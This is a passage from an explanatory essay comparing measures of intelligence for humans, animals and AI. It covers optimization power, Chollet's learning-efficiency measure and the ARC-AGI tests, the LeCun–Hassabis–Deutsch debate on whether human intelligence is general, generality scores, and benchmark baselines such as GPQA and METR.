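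A longer test might not have helped people, because Q-learning needs many moves to learn well and people found some of the complex patterns very difficult. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly blamed the choice of environments, because favouring simple ones left little room for social skills, rich interaction or building on earlier knowledge. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a longer account in Spanish, also gives the weighting towards simple environments as one reason people did not do especially well.

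This diagnosis is plausible, but it weakens the case for a neutral measure, because the researchers wanted to change the environments when the test did not rank people well above a simple program. Choosing a measure of brain size because it puts humans first has the same problem.

### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed another measure that does not refer to any species in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a list of possible outcomes and the agent's order of preference among them. The calculation has three steps:

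1. Count the outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved.
2. Divide by the total number of possible outcomes.
3. Express the result in bits, which means counting how many times you have to halve the whole set to get a share that small.

Optimization power measures how surprising a result would be if nothing had been aiming for it. If one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one achieved, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. One in a million is about 20 bits.

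The number of bits depends on how you count outcomes. Suppose a taxi driver wants to reach a particular house in a city with 1,024 houses, divided into 32 equal districts. Arriving there takes 10 bits if each house is a separate outcome, but only 5 if just the district counts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least as well without acting. If the taxi had a one in four chance of ending up at the house by default, arriving there counts as only 2 bits. But someone then has to decide what would have happened by default. One commenter on the paper notes that it is much easier to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert, and argues that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem.

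The measure also ignores how strong the preferences are. Achieving the second best of three equally likely outcomes scores about 0.6 bits, whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers measuring how far each outcome is above the worst one, but adding a disaster with no chance of happening could then reduce the agent's score almost to zero.

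A task that takes more bits of optimization power isn't always harder. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, one commenter compares two tasks that each produce a 10-million-bit file. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. Only two files meet this condition, so producing one takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization power, but a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the file has to play a pleasant song. Many more files would do, so the task takes fewer bits, but most people would find it much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for a mind that could only test files at random. In his view, what impresses people also depends on how easily they can see a method.

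Resources can substitute for intelligence too. An agent that tries 1,024 random outcomes and keeps the best will typically get about 10 bits, and doubling the number of tries adds about one more. Another commenter imagines a foolish person who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. That person can achieve things that Einstein could not, but nobody would call them more intelligent. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, rather than as the number of bits. His definition takes resources into account but also requires a choice of domains.

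Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They would also give a high score to an impossibly large table of prepared answers if it worked well in enough environments. The two approaches can therefore give different results for a machine that matches a person but uses a thousand times as much energy.

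### Choosing the environments

Both measures let people compare agents without first deciding that language, tool use or any other human skill is essential. The comparison is exact once someone has specified the goals and how much weight each environment or outcome gets. Oldenburg and colleagues treat Legg and Hutter's formula as an example of intelligence realism because it assumes that results from different environments can be added together. A pluralist can reject that assumption, and even a realist has to choose the weights.

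As with any list of abilities, the formula doesn't make one set of weights correct, but the purpose of a comparison can narrow the choice. A hospital deciding whether to use a doctor or an AI system for diagnosis can weight cases by how common and how serious they are, and has no reason to weight them by how short a program could describe them. The question of which species is most intelligent has no equally obvious set of weights.

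Researchers can still report which weights a ranking depends on. In the three-environment example, the specialist ranks higher only if the weight of environment 1 exceeds the weight of environment 2 plus four thirds of the weight of environment 3. Someone who thinks the generalist is more intelligent can then say which weight they would change and why.

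## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

An agent scores well on Legg and Hutter's measure if it performs well, whether it learned how or had the answers built in. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that this difference is what matters. He distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it learns tasks it did not know in advance.

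### How developers buy skill

Developers can give a machine skill by building in knowledge, as IBM's programmers did with Deep Blue, or by adding training data. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. A strong human player can often play well with a new character on the first try.

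Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores every situation it has encountered, along with a good response. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar old one. With unlimited practice data, this program could master any video game, although it hardly generalises.

Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in people because nobody is born knowing chess. Someone who plays well must have learned to, using abilities that would have helped with many other things. We can't infer the same from a machine's chess skill. Chollet argues that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn many new tasks. This is his reply to the complaint that critics of AI move the goalposts whenever a machine masters something.

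### The measure

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)]

- *Value* is how much we care about the task.
- *Skill* is the level the learner reaches.
- *Difficulty* is how far the task departs from what the learner already had. It is the share of the solution that neither the starting system nor the training examples supply.
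- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the learner receives in training, relative to the length of the solution. If the learner fails to absorb something and has to see it again, it counts again.

Suppose two learners take up a new game and both end up winning 80% of the time. Each started with 20% of the solution and had to work out 50% without help. Every round of practice offers 3% of the solution. The first learner absorbs everything at once and needs 10 rounds, so its experience is 0.3. The second has to see everything ten times and needs 100 rounds, so its experience is 3. With a value of 1, their scores are

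first learner: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8

second learner: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 3) = 0.125

The first learner scores 6.4 times as high as the second. The ratio is less than ten because both had the same head start. A program with the whole solution written in could also win 80% of the time, but it would have nothing left to work out, so the task's difficulty for it would be zero, and so would its score.

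Nobody can calculate these scores for a real learner, because the exact definitions use the length of the shortest possible program, as Legg and Hutter's do. Someone also has to choose the values, a choice Chollet calls entirely subjective. Oldenburg and colleagues list Chollet's work among realist attempts to measure intelligence across systems, but Chollet rejects a single absolute scale. He would compare two systems only on tasks that both can learn, at the same level of skill, and with similar prior knowledge.

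### Puzzles with coloured grids

With the paper, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Its tasks have the same format as the coloured-grid puzzles that Beger's group gave to people and AI. Each task gives about three examples of a rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line that bounces off obstacles. The solver has to draw the whole answer, cell by cell.

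No two tasks are the same, and the organisers keep some of them secret, so memorising answers should not help. The tasks use no words or pictures of familiar things. They rely on what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which humans seem to have from birth. This is the knowledge that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, along with basic number and geometry. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on the first test.

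A typical person does not solve all the tasks, even though the organisers say that humans can solve 100% of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the secret tasks of the first test, and between them solved every one. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that a larger study of 1,729 people recruited online found an average score of 64% on a public set of tasks. On the second test, at least two members of the public solved each task, but the average score was 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

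AI scores rose slowly at first and then very fast. The latest scores in the table come from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best competition entry, 2020 | 20% | – | – |
| OpenAI's o3, December 2024 | 75.7% | – | – |
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | – | 3% | – |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | – | – | 0.5% |
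| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

A score is weak evidence of efficiency unless we also know how much computing or money the system used. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's report that o3 could reach 87.5% on the first test, but only with 172 times as much computing as its lower-compute configuration. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Cheap systems have also improved. The winner of the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner, an open-source system that runs offline, scored 91.25%.

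Some of this skill may come from heavy practice, since a model can invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, suggests that this has happened, on purpose or by accident. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on puzzles given as numbers, it used the test's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, without having been told it. The model had evidently seen ARC data before, though this doesn't show how much the data helped.

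Skill at these puzzles can also be very narrow. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model trained only on ARC data. Training and testing together took about four hours on one chip. The model solved about 76% of the public tasks in the first test, but only about 17% of those in the second.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and acts by pressing a few keys and, in some games, clicking on cells. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, so trying everything at random earns very little.

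The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people played each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%.

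This scoring favors humans because people who gave up do not lower the baseline. momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that the rules guarantee high human scores. The original baseline was even harder to match because it used the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The early scores below 1% therefore exaggerated the gap between AI and a typical person, and the same bias makes the later results more impressive.

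In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at its highest effort setting, for about $475 per game. That run used the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game), which let the model keep only its written notes between moves. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning, it scored 98.6% for about $315 per game. The second harness seems to give a fairer comparison with people, since they don't forget their reasoning after every move. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that a generally intelligent system should manage with the standard one.

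With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. Once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. The foundation had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need more exploration than people do.

### What counts as experience

The count includes only actions taken during the game, not thinking, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The count also leaves out everything the player learned before the game.

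How much experience a learner has had depends on what we count. Suppose, for illustration, that a child has heard 50 million words by the age of ten and a model has trained on 10 trillion. The model has then had 200,000 times as much language. But suppose we count bytes of input instead, and the child's eyes send its brain one megabyte per second for 12 hours a day. Over ten years that adds up to about 158 terabytes, while the model's text, at six bytes per word, comes to 60 terabytes. By this measure, the child has had more than twice as much input as the model.

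Chollet's formula counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner, so neither total is the right input. Much of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a moment earlier, and most of what a model reads has nothing to do with coloured grids. Years of handling toys may be better preparation than a library of text for a puzzle about objects, though the text is much more useful for a law exam.

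A child also starts with what evolution has built in. Chollet treats this as a small prior, because natural selection adds information to genes very slowly and can record only what affects survival and stays true for a long time. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, and much of that has little to do with the brain. But if we instead count the hundreds of millions of years of trial and error that produced those genes, humans had by far the longest training of any system in the comparison.

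The formula treats what came before the starting point differently from what came after. Priors are whatever the system contains at the start, however much it took to put there, while experience includes every repetition. If we start a model at the end of pretraining, its training text counts only through what the model retained, but if we start before pretraining, a text it had to process a hundred times counts a hundred times. We face a similar choice with humans, between starting with a newborn baby and starting with an adult arriving at a test centre.

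This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the fast learner in the earlier example had already played many similar games, so it started with 60% of the solution and had to work out only 10%. Its score would then fall from 0.8 to 0.09, below the slow learner's 0.125.

The best models now learn these games in fewer actions than typical successful players do, but this doesn't show that the models have needed less experience over their whole history. The comparison is doubtful by Chollet's own rule, because he said that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. The third test tries to avoid this problem by using games unlike any that already exist, so that such knowledge is less useful.

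Developers can also spread an AI system's training across many copies, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. If a million copies of OpenAI Five were in use, its 45,000 years of practice would come to about 16 days per copy.

### Energy and money

Chollet notes that a measure of efficiency could also count other resources, including computing, time, risk and energy. He adds that a learner that needs little information will often need little energy too. Astra, however, used fewer actions than people but probably far more energy.

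The foundation paid its testers about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so Astra cost about 25 times as much. The gap in energy is much larger. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.3 watt-hours per game, which ARC Prize prices at less than a tenth of a cent. Astra's $315 also paid for chips, buildings and so on, so we can't compare it directly with the cost of running a brain. But even if only 1% of the $315 went on electricity at the same price, Astra would have used nearly 5,000 times as much energy as the brain.

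The human lead shrinks if we include the energy used to prepare the human and the model. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. Suppose training a model takes 50 million kilowatt-hours, as much as about 14,000 brains use in that time. If the model then does the work of 100,000 people, training takes 500 kilowatt-hours per person, a seventh of what each brain used. This comparison leaves out the energy needed to run the model and the rest of the human body.

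### Human knowledge and narrow puzzles

Chollet accepts that a mind with different inborn assumptions from ours could do badly on ARC-AGI however well it learned. He argues that every test assumes some knowledge, so it is better to list the assumptions openly, and that for now people can meaningfully assess intelligence only on tasks relevant to humans. He also thinks other primates share most of core knowledge.

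This is a reasonable defence of a test that compares AI with people. But it means the test can't show that humans learn more efficiently than octopuses, for example. The list of assumptions may also be incomplete, since an adult who has played many video games knows more about moving coloured blocks around a screen than a newborn does.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had shown that scores predicted success at anything else. He speculated that a system as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but said this might be completely wrong. ARC Prize says that Astra's result does not prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more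 open-ended. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and says the main unknown is how robust the ability is.

GPT-6.2 Astra did have trouble with housework. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that it came first of nine models at controlling a simulated robot, but that none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. This is weak evidence about how well the models learn, because the main problem was grasping objects. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts, then in ten of ten after researchers improved the control software.

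The way the designers choose tasks is a more serious limitation. They look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and they make a new version when AI catches up. The foundation defends this by saying the tests measure the remaining gap between AI and humans. Such a test can show that people still learn some things more efficiently, but not who learns more efficiently overall, because it leaves out tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people.

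### Slow learners that win

A medical student who learns slowly may still become a better doctor than faster classmates. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. Chollet himself says that other definitions may be valid and that his is meant to guide research.

Learning efficiently and performing well differ much more in machines than in people, because machines can practise so much more. A system that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person, but gets through it ten thousand times as fast, will reach the same level in a tenth of the time. OpenAI Five learned very inefficiently and still beat the champions. People who want to know whether AI will take their jobs, or gain power over people, have reason to care more about how well it performs than about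 how much practice it took.

Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure if we only want a machine to do one known task. But he argues that developers can give a machine skill only in situations they can foresee or collect data on. When something changes, an inefficient learner fails until someone trains it again. OpenAI Five failed this way when the public found new strategies.

How much this matters depends on how often unforeseen situations arise. *ARC-AGI-3* concedes that current models can automate work in any field, such as programming, where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check their answers. If developers keep extending this automation to more fields, a slow learner will meet fewer situations it hasn't practised for. It would still score low on Chollet's measure, but its human competitors could seldom exploit that weakness.

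## Whether human intelligence is general

Researchers often treat humans as the model of general intelligence and call machines narrow by comparison. But they use the word "general" in at least three senses:

- A mind is general *in principle* if it could learn any task that a computer can do, given enough time, memory and data.
- A mind is *broad* if it can do many different kinds of task, or learn to do them in a realistic time.
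- A mind is *even* if it does about as well on one kind of task as on another, however high or low that level is.

A new laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, so it has something like generality in principle, but it can do very little until someone installs programs on it. A surgeon who sails, speaks four languages and can't add up a restaurant bill has broad but uneven abilities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues imagine an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing harder. Its abilities would be even, but it wouldn't be very intelligent.

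The general factor *g* is something else again, because it summarises how scores correlate across a population.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that human generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a February 2025 talk in which LeCun had already called human intelligence "quite specialized" and the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) a misnomer.

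His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution shaped human minds for survival in the physical world.
2. People do badly at many tasks outside that range. They are poor at chess compared with machines, for example, because they can't remember and search enough possible moves.
3. People have trouble noticing their own blind spots, so they seldom think of the tasks they would fail.
4. Human intelligence therefore seems general to humans, but it is specialised.

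Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean succeeding at everything. His own argument relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation:

1. A system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.
2. The human brain is approximately a Turing machine, and so are the large models behind current AI.
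3. The brain is therefore general, even though any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning.
4. Human history supports this, because people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Chess is weak evidence for LeCun's view that human intelligence is narrow. Losing to a computer shows that people are limited at chess, but a mind could be mediocre at everything and still be general. The invention of chess is better evidence, and it suggests generality, because nobody's ancestors survived by playing it. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun's own test of intelligence is whether a mind can solve new problems without prior training, and people have done that in many fields.

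However, the 747 is evidence that human abilities are broad, not that humans could learn anything computable, and it is evidence about the species more than about any one person. A list of human inventions also contains only things that humans managed to invent. It shows that people can go far beyond what they evolved for, but not how much remains out of their reach, so it doesn't refute LeCun's point about blind spots.

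LeCun and three colleagues later added the argument that people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible tasks (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). Even for simple rules that give a yes or a no for every combination of some yes-or-no inputs, the number of possible rules grows very fast as inputs are added. Three inputs have eight combinations, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. With 60 inputs, writing down a single typical rule would take 2⁶⁰ bits, or about 144,000 terabytes.

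Neither a brain nor a computer could learn most of those rules, because almost all of them have no pattern and a learner would have to memorise every case. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Hassabis suggests that most things in nature, from cells to the orbits of planets, have a stable structure that a neural network could potentially learn. If he is right, the tasks people have reason to care about are a tiny and unusually learnable share of the total. Human failure at the rest would then be very weak evidence that humans are more specialised than AI.

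### Unlimited time and paper

Suppose a chess program chooses each move in a billion simple steps, which take a computer about a second. Someone who has never played chess could carry out the same steps with a pencil and enough paper, and would play exactly as well as the program. At one step every ten seconds for eight hours a day, each move would take about 950 years.

This person can beat the best human player in the world in the Turing-machine sense, but can't play chess at all in the ordinary sense. The ordinary sense is the useful one for comparing humans with AI, because nobody can spend 950 years on a move. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis in a similar way. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, but argue that even if it were, people could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, because their time, memory and attention are finite.

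Hassabis distinguishes between a system's generality in principle and what it can do. He described AI models as approximate Turing machines in December, but at Davos a month later he said that current AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

The claim that humans can learn anything may be roughly true of each profession taken separately, but no one has time to learn them all. A bright 18-year-old might be able to become a surgeon, a violinist, a patent lawyer or an engineer. If each takes ten years, a working life has room for four or five, and the early skills will fade while the person learns the later ones. An AI model can train on many professions at once.

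### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, starts from the same idea as Hassabis but draws a stronger conclusion. He thinks that nothing could ever be to humans as humans are to insects:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other.
3. The human brain is such a computer.
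4. Human brains can therefore think anything that an AGI can think, apart from limits on speed and memory.
5. Technology can give people as much speed and memory as the AGI has.

David Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can understand. The astrophysicist Martin Rees speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch answers that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have for centuries.

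Several participants in the discussion object that a computer may give a person an answer without helping them understand it. One expects that, with unlimited time and paper, they could calculate an enormous number by following a rule and still have no sense of what it meant. Another says that when a person solves a problem with a pencil, the understanding may belong to the person and pencil together rather than to the person alone. This participant accepts that someone whose brain gradually gained better hardware might come to understand anything, but adds that the enhanced person might be unable to explain it to their former self, just as an adult can't explain the mathematics behind semiconductors to a kindergartner, even one who can do every individual step.

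Memory is a more basic problem. Only a machine with unlimited memory is fully universal. If a theory is too large for anyone to hold in mind, limited memory also limits what people can understand. Deutsch accepts some of this, saying in an interview that many versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

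More than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of an adult literacy survey and have trouble with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. In *David Deutsch*, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, except in cases of brain damage, because they lack only knowledge, a suitable culture and enough desire to learn. That may be true of many of them. But, like Macphail's hypothesis that other vertebrates are equally intelligent, the claim is very hard to refute, since culture or motivation could explain any failure.

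Patel's other challenge was that if a cat shows a limited form of creativity when it works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, humans might have a limited form too. Deutsch replied that the cat has inherited a very sophisticated program that produces suitable behaviour in places it has never seen, and that it isn't creating an explanation. Much of his case depends on this reply, because if understanding comes in degrees, there is less reason to think that humans have reached the highest degree.

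Deutsch's view also makes generality in principle a poor way to rank species. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, in which case the hardware alone would not put humans above apes. On his account, a species can also be a universal explainer and still explain very little. He says humans had the ability to create explanations for hundreds of thousands of years while their knowledge barely advanced, because their cultures suppressed new ideas.

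If Deutsch is right, AI could surpass humans only in degree, though a large enough difference in speed would still matter a lot. Deutsch answers that people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking, but nobody can yet speed up a brain this way. When people ask whether AI is more intelligent than humans, they mean humans with their current brains.

### Replacing generality with adaptability

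Goldfeder and colleagues would give up general intelligence as a goal. They argue that calling humans general is circular, because people define "general" as the range of things that humans can do or learn, and then call humans general for covering that range. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He is extraordinary compared with other people but much weaker than the best computers, so they conclude that he isn't objectively good at chess.

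The circularity is real, but nothing is objectively good at chess in that sense, only good compared with some group. For example, a program that beats Carlsen may lose to a newer one.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure progress by how quickly the system learns something new. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject his use of humans as the benchmark. Their own definition still partly relies on that benchmark, because a system has to beat humans to qualify.

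Their summary of the idea is narrower than their formal definition because it covers only the *important* things humans can do. They don't define importance, though they mention options such as economic value and social agreement, and they regard the choice as largely separate from their argument.

Comparing two systems by how fast they learn, instead of how well they perform, still requires deciding how much each task counts. Suppose X learns to fold proteins in one day and to fold laundry in 100 days, while Y takes 20 days to learn each. With equal weights, X averages 50.5 days and Y averages 20, so Y adapts faster. If protein folding gets 90% of the weight, X averages 10.9 days and adapts faster than Y. X has the lower average whenever protein folding gets more than about 81% of the weight.

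If "any task" means every task, the formal definition doesn't need weights for human tasks, because a system that could learn to beat people at all of them would be the better learner however the tasks were weighted. But a single exception would then disqualify a system, so an AI that could learn every human job but could never learn to calm a frightened toddler would fail. It would pass the looser version only if someone decided that calming toddlers was unimportant.

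Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They argue that, with limited computing power, a system that concentrates on predicting protein structures should do it better than one that also has to fold laundry. Their example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on protein structures by concentrating on that problem alone. But they accept that learning one task can help with related ones, and that some large models send each input to a specialised part of the network. Such a model can handle many kinds of task even though its parts are specialised. Human brains have specialised parts too, so having them does not make a person or a model narrow.

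### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a way to measure evenness. They call it generality and separate it from capability, which is how far an agent gets. Their method begins by giving each task a difficulty and plotting the agent's success rate against it. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality depends on how close the curve is to a step, with complete success up to some difficulty and complete failure beyond it. The formulas are

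spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of solved tasks − capability))

generality = 1 / spread

Suppose there are 100 tasks, evenly spaced in difficulty from 0 to 10. A patchy agent solves half the tasks at every difficulty. A steady agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Both agents solve 50 tasks and have a capability of 5. For comparison, an upside-down agent solves only the tasks above difficulty 5.

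| | Tasks solved | Capability | Average difficulty of solved tasks | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 50 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Patchy agent | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Upside-down agent | 50 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | −1 |

The steady agent's spread is zero, so its generality is infinite. The last column uses a version of generality that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty.

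The patchy agent might solve every puzzle about shapes and none about words. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of profile strange, because the agent solves some of the hardest tasks and fails some of the easiest. The steady agent is more predictable, since anyone who knows its limit and a task's difficulty can tell whether it will succeed. But the patchy agent is more useful for a very hard puzzle about shapes.

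### Results for humans, animals and machines

People were only moderately general in a test by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who gave 496 people 23 mazes in which they had to collect as many dots as possible. Normalised generality averaged 0.31, and 13% of the people scored below zero, which means they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. Some individuals were very general, even though no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance.

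Forty-eight people averaged 0.45 on the letter series that Hernández-Orallo devised in the 1990s. Two programs built to look for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall, but most people were more general. The programs solved some difficult series with such steps but failed simple ones that followed other patterns.

Another comparison used data on humans, macaques and six neural networks, which had to identify distorted pictures of objects. Humans had the highest capability and the highest generality. On the easiest pictures, accuracy was always above 60% for humans and macaques, but not for any of the networks. The pictures varied little in difficulty, though, and the data came from 1,472 people but only five macaques.

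Ten rats, which had to tell new smells from as many as 71 familiar ones, averaged only 0.28. Their accuracy declined slightly over the whole range, whereas researchers had assumed that a rat would do well up to the limit of its memory and then fail. The number of smells was therefore a poor guide to whether a rat would succeed.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI of 2021. But when they reanalysed the test in which people and the Q-learning program followed a good and an evil character around a screen, the program was about as capable as the people and more general. Most of the AI systems were small programs or networks built for one kind of task, so we cannot infer from these results how evenly the models of 2026 perform. The results also do not measure how evenly anyone learns, because the subjects used skills they already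 had.

Generality scores from different tests aren't comparable, because each test has its own scale of difficulty. Humans, chimpanzees and orangutans together averaged a generality score of 0.91 on the Primate Cognition Test Battery, but that doesn't show that apes have more general intelligence than the people tested on mazes.

Defining difficulty also raises the problem of choosing weights again, because any agent becomes perfectly general if we call the tasks it solves easy and the tasks it fails hard. The choice of measure mattered in a less artificial case too, a comparison of 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into species. The more capable programs tended to be less general under one measure of difficulty (a correlation of −0.32) and slightly more general under another (0.11).

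The choice matters even more when comparing humans with machines. Most people can easily catch a ball but find it very hard to multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, while the multiplication is trivial for a computer. If tasks are ranked by how hard they are for humans, a computer that can multiply but can't catch looks uneven, and people look even almost by definition, whereas ranking them by how hard they are for computers means that people fail easy tasks.

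The letter series partly avoid this problem because their difficulty is based on the length and running time of the programs that produce them, not on how people did. People still did better on the easier series, so their evenness on that test isn't just a product of a human standard. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think a universal measure of difficulty may be possible. It would have to put catching a ball and multiplying two numbers on one scale.

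## Putting humans and AI on common scales

Nobody has a scale of difficulty that fits both catching a ball and multiplying 20-digit numbers, but several groups have put humans and AI on common scales for narrower sets of tasks. People usually use a much cruder method, comparing a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with a single human score and calling the model "human-level" if it matches. That phrase means little unless we know which people took the test and who chose the questions.

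### Who took the test and who chose the questions

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, at the level of a PhD student. In December 2024 the best AI models got about 75% of them right, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Whether that score is above or below expert level depends on which baseline is used. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the average for experts in each field at about 70%, while R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* gives an expert baseline of 81.2%.

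The higher figure comes from the experts who checked the questions when David Rein's group wrote the test in 2023. A question generally went into the Diamond set only if both of its expert checkers had answered it correctly and most skilled non-experts had got it wrong. This selection raises the checkers' own score, so we should expect other experts to do worse. The non-experts, who mostly had or were studying for doctorates in other fields, scored 34% on the full set of 546 questions, even with free use of the web. GPT-4 beat them in 2023 with 39%. Depending on which group of people it is compared with, AI reached human level on these questions in 2023, 2024 or 2025, when the best score rose to 93%.

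The choice of questions matters just as much. R&D World reports that the best models beat human chemists on average on a chemistry benchmark, while the top model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. A test-maker could put either humans or AI ahead by changing the proportion of chemistry and clock-reading questions.

Romero and colleagues cite a review that found these problems throughout AI evaluation. Researchers often tested whichever people were easiest to recruit, gave people and models different questions, or left out margins of error.

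### Working time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI, measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
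2. An AI model attempts each task about six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success *p* from the human time *t*: log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*).
4. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve passes through 50%.

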